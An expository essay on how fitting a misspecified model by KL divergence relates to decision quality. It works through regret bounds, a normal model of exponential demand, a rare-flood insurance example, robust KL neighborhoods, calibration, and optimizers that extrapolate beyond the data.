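# Predictive Fit and Decision Quality When Optimizing over the KL-Closest Model

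## Fitting by KL divergence and choosing by expected loss

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse one probability distribution predicts data than the distribution that generated them. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. As data accumulate, the two standard ways of fitting a statistical model, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating, generally converge to the member of the chosen family with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data.

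People usually fit a model to help them make a decision. A shop models demand to decide how much to stock, and an investor models returns to decide what to hold. The best decision depends on how much loss each kind of error causes, which the usual fitting procedures ignore. This does little harm if the family contains the true distribution and there are enough data, but if the family does not contain it, the closest model can predict well on average and still lead to a bad action. An optimizer searches for the action with the best predicted result, and the danger grows when it searches far from the data.

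### What the fit converges to

Suppose observations come independently from an unknown distribution P with density p. An analyst chooses a family of distributions Q(θ), with densities q(x; θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. In the normal family, for example, θ consists of a mean and a standard deviation. The log-likelihood of θ is the sum of log q(x; θ) over the observations x, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ with the largest sum. It is also the θ with the lowest average log score, where the log score of an observation x is −log q(x; θ). The score is low when the model gives the observation a high density.

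The KL divergence is an average of the same sort:

KL(P‖Q) = E[log(p(X) / q(X))]

Here and below, E denotes the average over outcomes X drawn from the truth P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, so KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) work out the divergence between two normals with the same standard deviation, which is half a nat when their means are one standard deviation apart.

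The link with likelihood takes two lines. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches E[log q(X; θ)], and

E[log q(X; θ)] = E[log p(X)] − E[log(p(X) / q(X; θ))]

= E[log p(X)] − KL(P‖Q(θ))

The term E[log p(X)] does not depend on θ, so the θ that maximizes the left side minimizes the KL divergence. This holds even when P is not in the family, in which case the family is misspecified and there is no true θ. Maximum likelihood then converges to the KL-closest model, provided that this model is unique and some regularity conditions hold.

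Fitting a model by KL divergence can be seen as a decision. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, describe a forecaster whose action is to announce a distribution and whose loss is a score. The score should be proper, so that forecasters minimize their own expected loss by announcing what they believe, and local, so that it depends only on the density at the observed outcome. Only the log score meets both requirements. Under the log score, KL(P‖Q) is the extra expected loss from announcing Q when P is true. The KL-closest model is therefore the best action in the family for someone whose only loss is the log score.

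A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it to a posterior by weighting each θ by the likelihood of the data. If the family is wrong, the posterior need not settle on one value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain several points, and that it may never converge within that set. For example, suppose a coin is fair but the family allows only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favor of 3/4 and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk. The analyst becomes nearly certain of one wrong value, then later of the other, and keeps switching between them forever.

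When the model has a single KL-closest member, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that in smooth models with finitely many parameters the posterior shrinks to that point, as maximum likelihood does, and takes on a normal shape around the maximum likelihood estimate. The result needs conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement on the prior, that it put some weight on densities near the target in KL terms, is not enough. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood is concave in the parameter and the prior is log-concave.

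Even when the posterior concentrates around the right value, its width can misstate the uncertainty. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the family consists of normals with variance 1, while the true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval for the mean has a half-width of 1.96/√n whatever σ is, but it would need a half-width of 1.96σ/√n to cover the mean in 95% of repeated samples. With σ = 3, the interval covers the mean only about 49% of the time.

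More data do not fix these problems. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) notes that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a misspecified likelihood generally stays. Further observations locate the KL-closest model more precisely but do not reduce its distance from the truth.

### Choosing an action

Let ℓ(a, x) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is x. The expected loss of an action is L(a) = E[ℓ(a, X)], where the expectation is over the true distribution of X. If a* is the action with the lowest expected loss, the regret of any other action a is L(a) − L(a*). Because regret is defined under the true distribution, an action can have a low expected loss under the fitted model and still have a large regret.

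The common procedure, estimate-then-optimize, fits θ by maximum likelihood and then takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the fitted model. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) give the conditions under which the estimate converges to the KL-closest parameter in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. When the family contains the truth, that parameter is the true one and regret goes to zero as the sample grows. Under standard smoothness conditions, it does so at a rate of one over the sample size. When the family is misspecified, the shop or the investor ends up with the action that is best under the KL-closest model, and its regret need not be zero.

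The remaining regret has two parts. The first comes from choosing θ by likelihood, and Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) isolate it in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. It is the true expected cost of acting on the KL-closest member, minus the lowest true expected cost achievable by acting on any member of the same family. The second part comes from the family itself and is positive only when no member leads to a*.

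Bayesian decision theory provides a basis for fitting the model first and considering the loss afterwards. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, by Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, describes the procedure. The analyst computes the posterior from the prior and the data alone, then averages the loss of each action over the posterior and takes the action with the lowest average. Two shops can therefore share a posterior but order different amounts if storage is expensive for one and empty shelves are expensive for the other.

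This division of labor assumes that the posterior is exact and that the family contains the truth. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues study what happens when the posterior is only approximate. The problem with a KL-closest model is that the second assumption fails, and computing the posterior exactly does not fix that. Many fitting criteria eventually lead to the same θ if the family contains the truth, but Jewson points out that under misspecification they lead to different ones, even with the same model and data. The two shops may then need different values of θ, and the likelihood supplies only the one that suits the log score.

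A misspecified model family can still lead to the best action, depending on which features of the distribution matter under the loss. For example, if the loss is the squared distance between the action and the outcome, the best action is the true mean, so any fitted model with the right mean leads to that action, even if it describes the rest of the distribution badly.

### A normal model of exponential demand

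To illustrate the mismatch, suppose a shop's demand per period is exponential with mean 100 units, so small demands are the most common and there is a long tail of large ones. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) also uses an exponential distribution for the total demand facing a seller who must order in advance. The shop's analyst, though, fits a normal distribution.

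*Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) proves that exactly one normal minimizes KL(truth‖normal), and that it has the same mean and variance as the truth. An exponential distribution with mean 100 also has a standard deviation of 100, so the KL-closest normal has mean 100 and standard deviation 100. *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry* (2026) states more generally that two distributions with the same matched averages have the same closest member, however else they differ. Demand that fell close to 0 in half the periods and close to 200 in the other half would have nearly the same closest normal, although it would rarely be near 100.

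The two distributions divide their probability as follows.

| Demand | Exponential truth | KL-closest normal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0 to 50 | 39.3% | 15.0% |
| 50 to 100 | 23.9% | 19.1% |
| 100 to 200 | 23.3% | 34.1% |
| 200 to 300 | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Above 300 | 5.0% | 2.3% |

The normal puts almost a sixth of its probability on negative demand, which is impossible. It gives far too little probability to demands between 0 and 50 and too much to those between 100 and 300. Its median is 100, whereas the true median is about 69. Demand exceeds 400 in 1.8% of periods, but the normal gives this a probability of only 0.14%.

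The fitted normal can put so much probability below zero because of the direction of the divergence. KL(truth‖normal) averages over demands that occur, and demand is never negative. Probability below zero therefore raises the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the demands that do occur. The reverse divergence, KL(normal‖truth), would be infinite for the same model.

A lemma in *Moment Matching Denoising Gibbs Sampling* (2023) shows that the KL divergence remaining at the best-fitting normal equals the entropy of that normal minus the entropy of the truth. Entropy here is the average log score of a distribution on data drawn from it. More sales data would not reduce the remaining divergence, which for the shop is about 0.42 nats per observation, roughly the divergence between two normals with standard deviation 100 and means 92 units apart.

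### Two different failures

The normal fits the shop's low demand poorly because the log score gives so much weight to the tail. The 5% of periods with demand above 300 contribute half of the variance, and the variance determines the width of the normal. The poor fit is not due to a lack of data. Nearly four periods in ten have demand below 50, so a year or two of records is enough to show how common low demand is.

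A normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 50 would do better for someone who cared about low demand. It gives 34% to each of the ranges 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, which on the whole is closer to the truth than the KL-closest normal's 15% and 19%. Yet its KL divergence is about 1.7 nats, four times as large, and a single period with a demand of 400 adds about 19 nats more to its total log score than to that of the KL-closest normal. Jewson and colleagues note that, in general, minimizing KL divergence puts great weight on the tails, and when the remaining divergence is large, the fitted model can describe the center very poorly. We can call this failure misplaced accuracy, meaning that the data cover the region that matters to the decision but the fit is accurate somewhere else.

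The other failure is poor coverage, where the data contain few or no examples of the actions that the optimizer will choose. Suppose that the shop has always charged between 9 and 11 dollars, and that in this range average demand follows the line 150 − 5 × price almost perfectly. An optimizer maximizing revenue would raise the price to 15 dollars, where the line predicts 75 sales and revenue of 1,125 dollars, compared with 1,000 at a price of 10. But if a rival sells the same product for 12 dollars, actual sales at 15 may be close to zero. The likelihood can't be used to detect this problem because it is averaged only over the recorded prices, where a model that includes the rival and one that doesn't would fit equally well.

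The analyst can see misplaced accuracy in a histogram of past demand and correct it from the same records, using a richer model family or a criterion that accounts for the costs. When coverage is poor, the model can still fit fresh data very well if those data also come from prices between 9 and 11. To learn what happens at 15, the shop has to try a higher price or use knowledge from outside its records. Until it does, it is safer to keep the optimizer near the prices the shop has tried.

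## What a good fit guarantees about a decision

When coverage is not a problem, the outcomes that matter to the decision come from the same distribution as the data, whichever action the optimizer picks. A small KL divergence then limits the regret, provided losses are bounded. For many practical decisions, though, this limit is too weak to be useful.

### A bound on regret

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts a ceiling on it:

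TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

To see why, let p and q be the probabilities under P and Q of the event on which they differ most. Recording only whether this event happens cannot increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to show that the two-outcome divergence is at least 2(p − q)². Both quantities are zero at q = p. As q moves away from p, the divergence changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) and 2(p − q)² changes at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the divergence grows at least as fast as 2(p − q)².

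Now suppose that all losses lie in an interval of length B. The expected loss of any action under P then differs from its expected loss under Q by at most B·TV(P, Q). Write L(a) for the true expected loss, as before, and L_Q(a) for the expected loss under the model. If â is the model's favorite action and a* is the truly best one, the regret is

L(â) − L(a*) = [L(â) − L_Q(â)] + [L_Q(â) − L_Q(a*)] + [L_Q(a*) − L(a*)]

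The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the lowest expected loss under the model. Each of the other two is at most B·TV(P, Q). Therefore

regret ≤ 2B·TV(P, Q) ≤ B·√(2·KL(P‖Q))

The bound does not depend on the number of actions, so an optimizer can compare millions of them without weakening the guarantee, as long as the action does not affect the distribution of outcomes. If the model family also contains the true distribution, the guarantee improves with more data. A maximum likelihood fit with k parameters and n observations typically has a KL divergence of about k/(2n), which makes the bound about B·√(k/n). With two parameters and 1,000 observations, that is about 4.5% of B.

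Under misspecification, the divergence cannot fall below that of the KL-closest model, so the bound stops improving there. For the shop's normal model of demand, this minimum is 0.42 nats, so the bound never falls below 92% of B. At 0.5 nats the bound equals B, which guarantees nothing because regret can never exceed B. A better proof could not tighten the bound much at such divergences. For example, if a coin always lands heads and the model gives heads a probability of one half, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Someone who trusts the model is indifferent between heads and tails, and may bet on tails and lose every time.

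In practice, the analyst also does not know the KL divergence. A model's average log score on fresh data estimates the divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, and that entropy is unknown. The analyst can therefore estimate how much closer one model is to the truth than another, but not how close either is.

The bound also requires a finite B. Suppose damage can be arbitrarily large, and some enormous damage M has true probability ε but a much smaller probability q under the model. This adds roughly ε·log(ε/q) nats to the KL divergence and about εM to the expected loss. Under a model with a heavy tail, such as a lognormal model of insurance claims, log(1/q) grows much more slowly than M. We can then choose ever larger M and smaller ε so that the divergence goes to zero while the expected loss goes to infinity. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*,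 point out that an analyst can always cap the loss, if necessary at a figure like the gross domestic product of the United States. That restores the bound, but with a B of about 30 trillion dollars, guaranteeing regret below a million dollars would require a KL divergence of less than 10⁻¹⁵ nats.

### A rare flood

Even with a modest B, a model can be very close to the truth in KL terms and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a shop's cellar floods in any week with probability 0.001, or about once in 19 years, and a flood ruins 10,000 dollars' worth of stock. For 5 dollars a week, the owner can rent pumps that prevent all damage. The owner's model describes ordinary water levels well but gives a flood a probability of only 0.0001. Errors of this size are easy to make in the tail of a distribution. The KL-closest normal in the demand example understates the chance of a demand above 400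 by a factor of 13.

Under the model, going without pumps costs 1 dollar a week on average, so the owner doesn't rent them. The true average cost is 10 dollars, and the regret is 5 dollars a week. The owner pays twice as much as necessary, yet the KL divergence between the two flood forecasts is tiny:

0.001·log(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999·log(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats

A tenfold error in the probability of a flood worsens the expected log score about as much as moving the mean of a normal distribution by a twentieth of a standard deviation. An analyst who chooses between models of the water level by their log score would therefore accept that error in return for a very slight improvement in the description of ordinary weeks. The analyst is also unlikely to discover the error soon from the records. There is a 37% chance of no flood in 1,000 weeks, in which case the wrong forecast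 gets the better log score.

Pinsker's bound allows a regret of up to 530 dollars a week here. The bound is loose because its proof uses 4 in place of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is close to 4 only when the probability q is near one half and is about 10,000 when q is 0.0001. The actual total variation distance is only 0.0009, but even that gives a bound of 2 × 10,000 × 0.0009 = 18 dollars, more than three times the price of the pumps.

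The bound scales with the largest possible loss, 10,000 dollars, but the decision depends on a difference of a few dollars a week. To guarantee a regret below 5 dollars by Pinsker's inequality, the owner would need a divergence of about a ten-millionth of a nat. Cheap protection against rare disasters generally involves a similar gap between the largest loss and the difference that decides the choice, so average predictive fit is a poor guide to whether to buy it.

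### When the loss suits the model

The same KL divergence can lead to no regret under one loss and considerable regret under another. In the demand example, the KL-closest normal has the right mean, so the shop has no regret under squared error. If instead each unsold unit and each missed sale costs one dollar, the best order is the median of demand. Ordering the normal's median of 100 gives a true average loss of 73.6 dollars per period, while ordering the true median of 69 gives 69.3 dollars. The regret is 4.3 dollars, and more data will not reduce it. A normal with mean 69 and the same standard deviation leads to the best order, even though its KL divergence is higher, at 0.47 nats instead of 0.42.

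Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, calls a loss "associated" with a model when a smaller KL divergence always means better decisions. Squared error is associated with a normal regression model whose variance σ² is fixed, because for such a model

KL = (expected squared error) / (2σ²) − constant

Ranking the members of this family by KL divergence is the same as ranking them by squared error, however wrong the family is. This result is stronger than Pinsker's because it guarantees the best squared-error predictions in the family even when the divergence is far above 0.5 nats. The guarantee doesn't extend to absolute error, because the errors may not be symmetric around the mean, and the fitted mean can then be far from the true median.

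An analyst who knows the loss in advance can choose a likelihood to suit it. Grünwald builds one proportional to exp(−λ·|error|), with λ a positive constant, so that fitting by KL divergence amounts to minimizing absolute error. But someone with a different loss may then need a different fit, so one fitted model may no longer serve everyone.

### Testing a particular decision

An analyst can ask how wrong the model would have to be for a particular choice to change, instead of bounding the regret for all decisions at once. Watson and Holmes describe a procedure for this that builds on robust control and on work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. The analyst considers every distribution P with KL(P‖Q) ≤ C, where Q is the model and C is a chosen radius, and finds the one under which the chosen action does worst.

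To compare the model's favorite action a with a rival b, let d(x) = ℓ(a, x) − ℓ(b, x) be the extra loss from choosing a when the outcome is x. The average of d is negative under the model, since a is the favorite. The worst distribution in the neighborhood is the one with the highest average of d, and its density has a simple form:

q_λ(x) = q(x)·exp(λ·d(x)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) is the constant that makes the total probability one, and λ ≥ 0 depends on the radius. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. It makes each outcome more or less likely according to how much it counts against the chosen action. To see why no other distribution does more damage at the same distance, rearrange the definition of the KL divergence, writing Q_λ for the tilted distribution:

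E_P[d] − KL(P‖Q)/λ = (log Z(λ) − KL(P‖Q_λ))/λ

The left side is the loss under P minus a penalty for P's distance from the model. On the right side, only KL(P‖Q_λ) depends on P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P is the tilted distribution Q_λ.

The analyst then increases λ until the average of d reaches zero, where the choice changes. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution at that point is the critical radius. It equals −log Z(λ), so the analyst can also find it by minimizing log E_Q[exp(λ·d(X))] over λ and negating the minimum.

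For the flood, the choice changes when going without pumps costs 5 dollars a week, which happens at a flood probability of 0.0005. Tilting reaches this by multiplying the odds of a flood by five, and the divergence is

0.0005·log(0.0005/0.0001) + 0.9995·log(0.9995/0.9999) ≈ 0.0004 nats

The true distribution, at 0.0014 nats from the model, lies well beyond the point where the decision reverses.

The arguments are in the same order here as in fitting, with the possible truth first and the model second. Fitting varies the model while the truth stays fixed, whereas this test varies the truth while the model stays fixed. Watson and Holmes also consider the reverse neighborhood, KL(Q‖P) ≤ C. The worst distribution there has no simple formula, so they find it numerically. In the flood example, the choice would change at a radius of about 0.00024 nats in that direction, so a reported radius is ambiguous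 unless its direction is stated.

For small radii, the worst average of d is approximately its average under the model plus √(2C) times its standard deviation under the model. This follows from Watson and Holmes's proof that the expected loss initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. Actions with variable losses are therefore the main concern. In the flood example, the approximation gives a critical radius of 0.0008 nats, twice the correct value, because the losses are so skewed.

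Tilting can only change the weight of outcomes that have positive probability under the model. If the model gave floods a probability of zero, no finite radius would include a distribution with floods. A similar problem arises when the analyst tilts by reweighting simulated outcomes, as Watson and Holmes do. A thousand weeks simulated from the owner's model contain no flood about 90% of the time, and going without pumps would then look perfectly safe however the weeks were reweighted.

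A small critical radius means that some nearby distribution reverses the choice, but that distribution may be unlikely. In a fictitious example about an infectious disease, Watson and Holmes compare public funding of a vaccine with the status quo, which has a slightly lower expected loss but more variable losses. When they evaluate each policy under its own worst distribution, vaccination becomes the better choice at a very small radius. But when they reweight the simulated outcomes at random, the status quo remains more likely to be the best policy, even for large perturbations.

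A change of decision does not always matter much, either. The same article examines schedules for breast cancer screening, where the optimal schedule under the model is a first screening at age 59 and another every 15 months. Very small changes to the model make a different schedule optimal, but similar schedules have almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. In the cellar example, by contrast, the expected losses of the two options differ by a factor of two at the true flood probability. An analyst should therefore report the regret at plausible distances from the model as well as the critical radius.

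### How large a neighborhood?

The test gives a critical radius, but the analyst must still decide whether the truth could be that far away. Watson and Holmes say this "remains an open problem." One of their suggestions is to examine radii up to the point where 99% of the weight falls on 1% of the simulated outcomes. The radius at that point is at least 4.5 nats, more than 10,000 times the critical radius in the flood example, so this limit rules out very little.

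They also mention Robert McCulloch's 1989 proposal to translate KL divergences into coin tosses. On that scale, 0.0004 nats is the error of thinking a coin is fair when it lands heads 51.4% of the time. Even a divergence this small is enough to reverse the owner's decision. Watson and Holmes doubt that the translation helps much with continuous distributions. The flood example suggests that it can mislead even with two outcomes, because the same divergence can correspond to a small error in a probability near one half or a fivefold error in the probability of a rare event.

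Hansen and Sargent suggest asking how easily one could distinguish the model from its rivals with the available data. The analyst picks a probability of selecting the wrong model and finds the corresponding radius. Suppose the owner has 1,000 weeks of records and must decide whether the flood probability is 0.0001 or 0.0005. The best rule is to choose the higher value only if the records include a flood. This rule is wrong 10% of the time when the lower value is true and 61% of the time when the higher one is, or 35% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reducing the average error to 5% would take more than 300 years of records. By this standard, the owner has no good reason to exclude a flood probability of 0.0005, and the decision not to rent the pumps is fragile. I think this is the most useful of the suggestions because it ties the radius to evidence. The analyst must still judge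 what error rate is acceptable, and the method covers only errors that past data could in principle reveal.

*Statistical Science* published the article in 2016 with comments by other statisticians, and several of the comments were about the neighborhoods. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, call KL neighborhoods "rather abstract objects" about which people have no intuition, and conclude that the radius can only be set case by case. They also doubt that the method extends well beyond choices between a few discrete actions.

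Their most serious objection concerns neighborhoods around a posterior for a parameter. If the posterior for a mean is normal with standard deviation 1/√n, a radius of 0.02 nats lets the posterior mean shift by at most 0.2/√n, which is 0.02 with 100 observations and 0.002 with 10,000. The decision therefore looks more robust as data accumulate, although the error from misspecification stays the same. The flood test avoids this problem because its neighborhood surrounds the forecast of the outcome, which does not keep narrowing with more data.

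Glad and Hjort (2016), in *Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards*, would rather build the extra uncertainty into the model from the start and let the data determine how large the neighborhood should be. This is attractive when the data are informative about the error, as the shop's histogram of demand is. Twenty years of flood records provide too little information about the error, so the answer would depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, point out that an analyst who knew exactly how the model was wrong would fix it, but one who allows for too many possible errors may have little useful to say about the decision.

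### A criterion for models known to be wrong

The test shows when a decision is fragile, but the owner still has to decide. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for someone who has a set of models, such as several climate models, and suspects that none of them is true. Instead of a fixed radius, the rule uses a charge for distance. It evaluates each action under the distribution that maximizes

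expected loss − λ × (KL divergence from the nearest model in the set)

and picks the action for which this maximum is lowest. The number λ, in dollars per nat, expresses how much the decision maker trusts the models. (It plays the opposite role to the λ used for tilting, where a larger value means a larger departure from the model.) Distributions outside the set serve as what the article calls a "protective belt" around the models. For a single model Q, the maximum has a closed form:

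λ·log E_Q[exp(ℓ(a, X)/λ)]

With several models, the decision maker computes this value for each one and takes the highest. As λ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary expected loss under the model, so a decision maker with several models minimizes the highest expected loss among them.

The argument for the rule starts from two rankings of the actions. The first is incomplete and puts one action above another only if it does at least as well under every model in the set, after allowing for that model's possible misspecification. The second is complete, because the decision maker has to choose. It must agree with the incomplete ranking wherever the incomplete one ranks two actions, and otherwise it must favor a sure outcome over an uncertain one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that these requirements and some technical axioms hold exactly when the decision maker follows a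 rule of this form, with some measure of distance between distributions. KL divergence is the most tractable special case, and an appendix gives separate axioms for it.

The axioms do not determine λ. In the flood example, the pumps always cost 5 dollars, while the score for going without them depends heavily on λ. It is 1.7 dollars at λ = 10,000, 3.2 at 5,000, 29 at 2,000 and 1,164 at 1,000. The owner should rent the pumps if λ is below about 3,760 dollars per nat, but few shop owners could say whether theirs is. The rule gives a consistent way to act on distrust of a model, but choosing how much to distrust it is as hard as choosing the radius was.

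The requirement to favor sure outcomes is also strong, since it makes the decision maker act on the least favorable model in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore consider replacing the worst case over models with an average weighted by a prior. They interpret a prior probability, when no model is true, as a belief about which model fits the truth best. With KL divergence as the distance, this is a belief about which model in the set is KL-closest to the truth.

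### Calibration

Calibration gives a different kind of guarantee. A forecaster of a yes-or-no event is calibrated if the event happens 10% of the time when the forecast is 10%, 60% of the time when it is 60%, and so on. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain this by imagining a world in which the event always happens with exactly the forecast probability. The forecaster is calibrated if pairs of forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution in that world as in the real one.

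If a decision maker's payoff depends only on the action and the outcome, and the action depends only on the forecast, then the average payoff is the same in both worlds. The payoffs that the decision maker predicts from the forecasts are therefore right on average. This holds for any such payoff and does not require a bound on the KL divergence or a model family that contains the truth. Gopalan and Hu also show that no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a higher average payoff than treating the forecasts as true probabilities. Conversely, if treating the forecasts as true probabilities is optimal for every decision problem, the forecaster must be calibrated.

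The owner's flood model is not calibrated, since it always gives a flood probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001. For imperfectly calibrated forecasts, Gopalan and Hu prove that trusting the forecasts, rather than making the best use of them, loses at most twice the average calibration error times the range of payoffs. For the owner, this bound is 2 × 0.0009 × 10,000 = 18 dollars a week, which equals the total variation bound and is far below Pinsker's 530. But to check the calibration of forecasts for such a rare event, the owner would have to count floods, which would again require centuries of records.

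Calibrated forecasts can also be too uninformative to support the best decision. Suppose one week in ten is wet, with a flood probability of 0.0091, and the probability in all other weeks is 0.0001. The overall probability is still 0.001, so a forecaster who gives 0.001 every week is perfectly calibrated. An owner who trusts this forecaster rents the pumps every week and pays 5 dollars, exactly as predicted. Renting them only in wet weeks would cost an average of 1.40 dollars a week, including the damage from floods in other weeks, so the owner's regret is 3.60 dollars a week.

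The guarantee can also fail if the stakes vary with something the forecast leaves out. If the cellar holds 20,000 dollars of stock in wet weeks and 10,000 in dry weeks, the constant forecast implies an average loss of 11 dollars a week without pumps, but the true average is 19.10. A stronger property, multicalibration, requires the forecasts to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, such as wet weeks and dry weeks. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of subgroups also ensures that the forecasts do well against a chosen class of alternatives on a wide range of losses. The analyst still has to choose subgroups that capture the differences relevant to the decision.

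These averages cover only the cases in the data, so a sales forecaster can be calibrated at the prices a shop has tried and badly wrong at others. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the best price is among those tried.

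## When the optimizer leaves the data

A shop's price affects its sales, so a model of sales has to give a separate distribution of outcomes for each price. Let x be the input, here the price, and y the outcome. The true distribution of y at x is p(y|x), and the model's is q(y|x; θ). The inputs in the data have a density p₀(x), which is high at prices the shop has often charged and zero at prices it has never charged. As data accumulate, maximum likelihood converges to the θ that minimizes

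∫ p₀(x) · KL(p(·|x)‖q(·|x; θ)) dx

This follows from applying the definition of KL divergence to pairs (x, y). The true density of a pair is p₀(x)·p(y|x). The model describes sales at a given price, not how the shop sets its prices, so its density for the pair is p₀(x)·q(y|x; θ). The factor p₀(x) cancels inside the logarithm but remains as a weight in the average. Where p₀(x) is zero, the model can therefore be wrong by any amount without fitting the data any worse.

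### The density ratio

Suppose the optimizer proposes inputs with density π(x), and let e(x) be any nonnegative measure of the model's error at x, such as the KL divergence there. Multiplying and dividing by p₀(x) gives

E_π[e] = ∫ (π(x)/p₀(x)) · e(x) · p₀(x) dx ≤ W · E_p₀[e]

where W is the largest value of the density ratio π(x)/p₀(x). The average error where the optimizer goes is therefore at most W times the average error on the data. If the data contain ten prices equally often and the optimizer settles on one of them, W is 10, and the error at that price really can be ten times the average, since all of the error may lie there. If the optimizer proposes a price that is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

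Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, apply Pinsker's inequality to the optimizer's proposals. If the KL divergence averages ε over the proposals, the model's probability that a proposal meets a given goal is off by at most √(ε/2) on average. With a divergence of 0.017 nats on the data, this bound is 0.09 when W is 1 and 0.29 when W is 10. Bounding regret requires accuracy at the best input as well as the chosen one, because the optimizer can miss a better input that the model underrates.

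The number of candidates matters too, even if they all come from the same distribution as the data. Suppose a model badly overrates one design in 1,000, and an optimizer picks the top-rated design from a pool of 1,000. About 63% of pools will contain at least one badly overrated design, and the optimizer will choose one if the error is large enough. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that a model can explain nearly all of the variation in true values and still rank the worst candidate first. It also shows that when errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate for the top-ranked of N candidates can still grow in proportion to σ√(log N).

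More data of the same kind may not help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer. One concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can query such a function finds its minimum efficiently, and a modest number of random samples is enough to predict its values accurately on average. Yet no algorithm given only a modest number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum, whichever distribution the samples come from. The minimum depends on how the variables are grouped, and random samples almost never reveal the groups that matter.

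Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the optimizer's path is enough for several standard algorithms. Suppose a greedy algorithm picks ten items one at a time, always adding the one that raises the total value most, and each item adds less value as the collection grows. With exact values, it achieves at least 65% of the best possible total. If the learned values are within 1% of the truth for every collection the algorithm evaluates, their formula still guarantees 59%. But the learned values determine which collections it evaluates, so the analyst does not know in advance where the model has to be accurate.

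### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true average payoff from an input x is x − x²/4, which rises to a maximum of 1 at x = 2 and then falls faster and faster. The inputs in the data are uniform on [0, 1], and each observed payoff includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst knows this standard deviation and fits a straight line.

With the noise fixed, the KL-closest line minimizes squared error. The line closest to x² on [0, 1] is x − 1/6, so the line closest to the payoff is

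x − (x − 1/6)/4 = 0.75x + 0.042

The gap between the line and the curve is (x² − x + 1/6)/4, and its average square is about 0.00035. Dividing this average by twice the noise variance, 0.02, gives an average KL divergence of 0.017 nats. The line explains over 99% of the variation in mean payoff, and its largest error on [0, 1] is 0.042, less than half the noise's standard deviation.

Because the line slopes upward, the optimizer always chooses the largest input it may use.

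| Largest x allowed | Predicted payoff | True payoff | Best available payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.54 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.54 | −15 | 1 | 16 |

The model and its fit to the data are the same in every row. With a limit of 2, the prediction is too high by 0.54, but there is no regret because the true payoff is still rising. Beyond 2, the regret is a quarter of the squared distance from 2. At x = 10, the KL divergence is about 25,000 nats, but it doesn't count toward the fit.

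When the optimizer can search all of [0, 10], it would choose x = 0 under a downward-sloping line, where the payoff is 0 and the regret is 1. No sloping line can do better, because its highest point is always at one end of the interval. The family of straight lines therefore accounts for 1 of the regret of 16, and choosing the line by likelihood accounts for the other 15. But every downward-sloping line fits the data badly, with an average divergence of at least 2.4 nats, over 130 times that of the best line. If the data covered [0, 10] evenly, the closest line would be −1.5x + 4.17, whose divergence on [0, 1] is about 470 nats.

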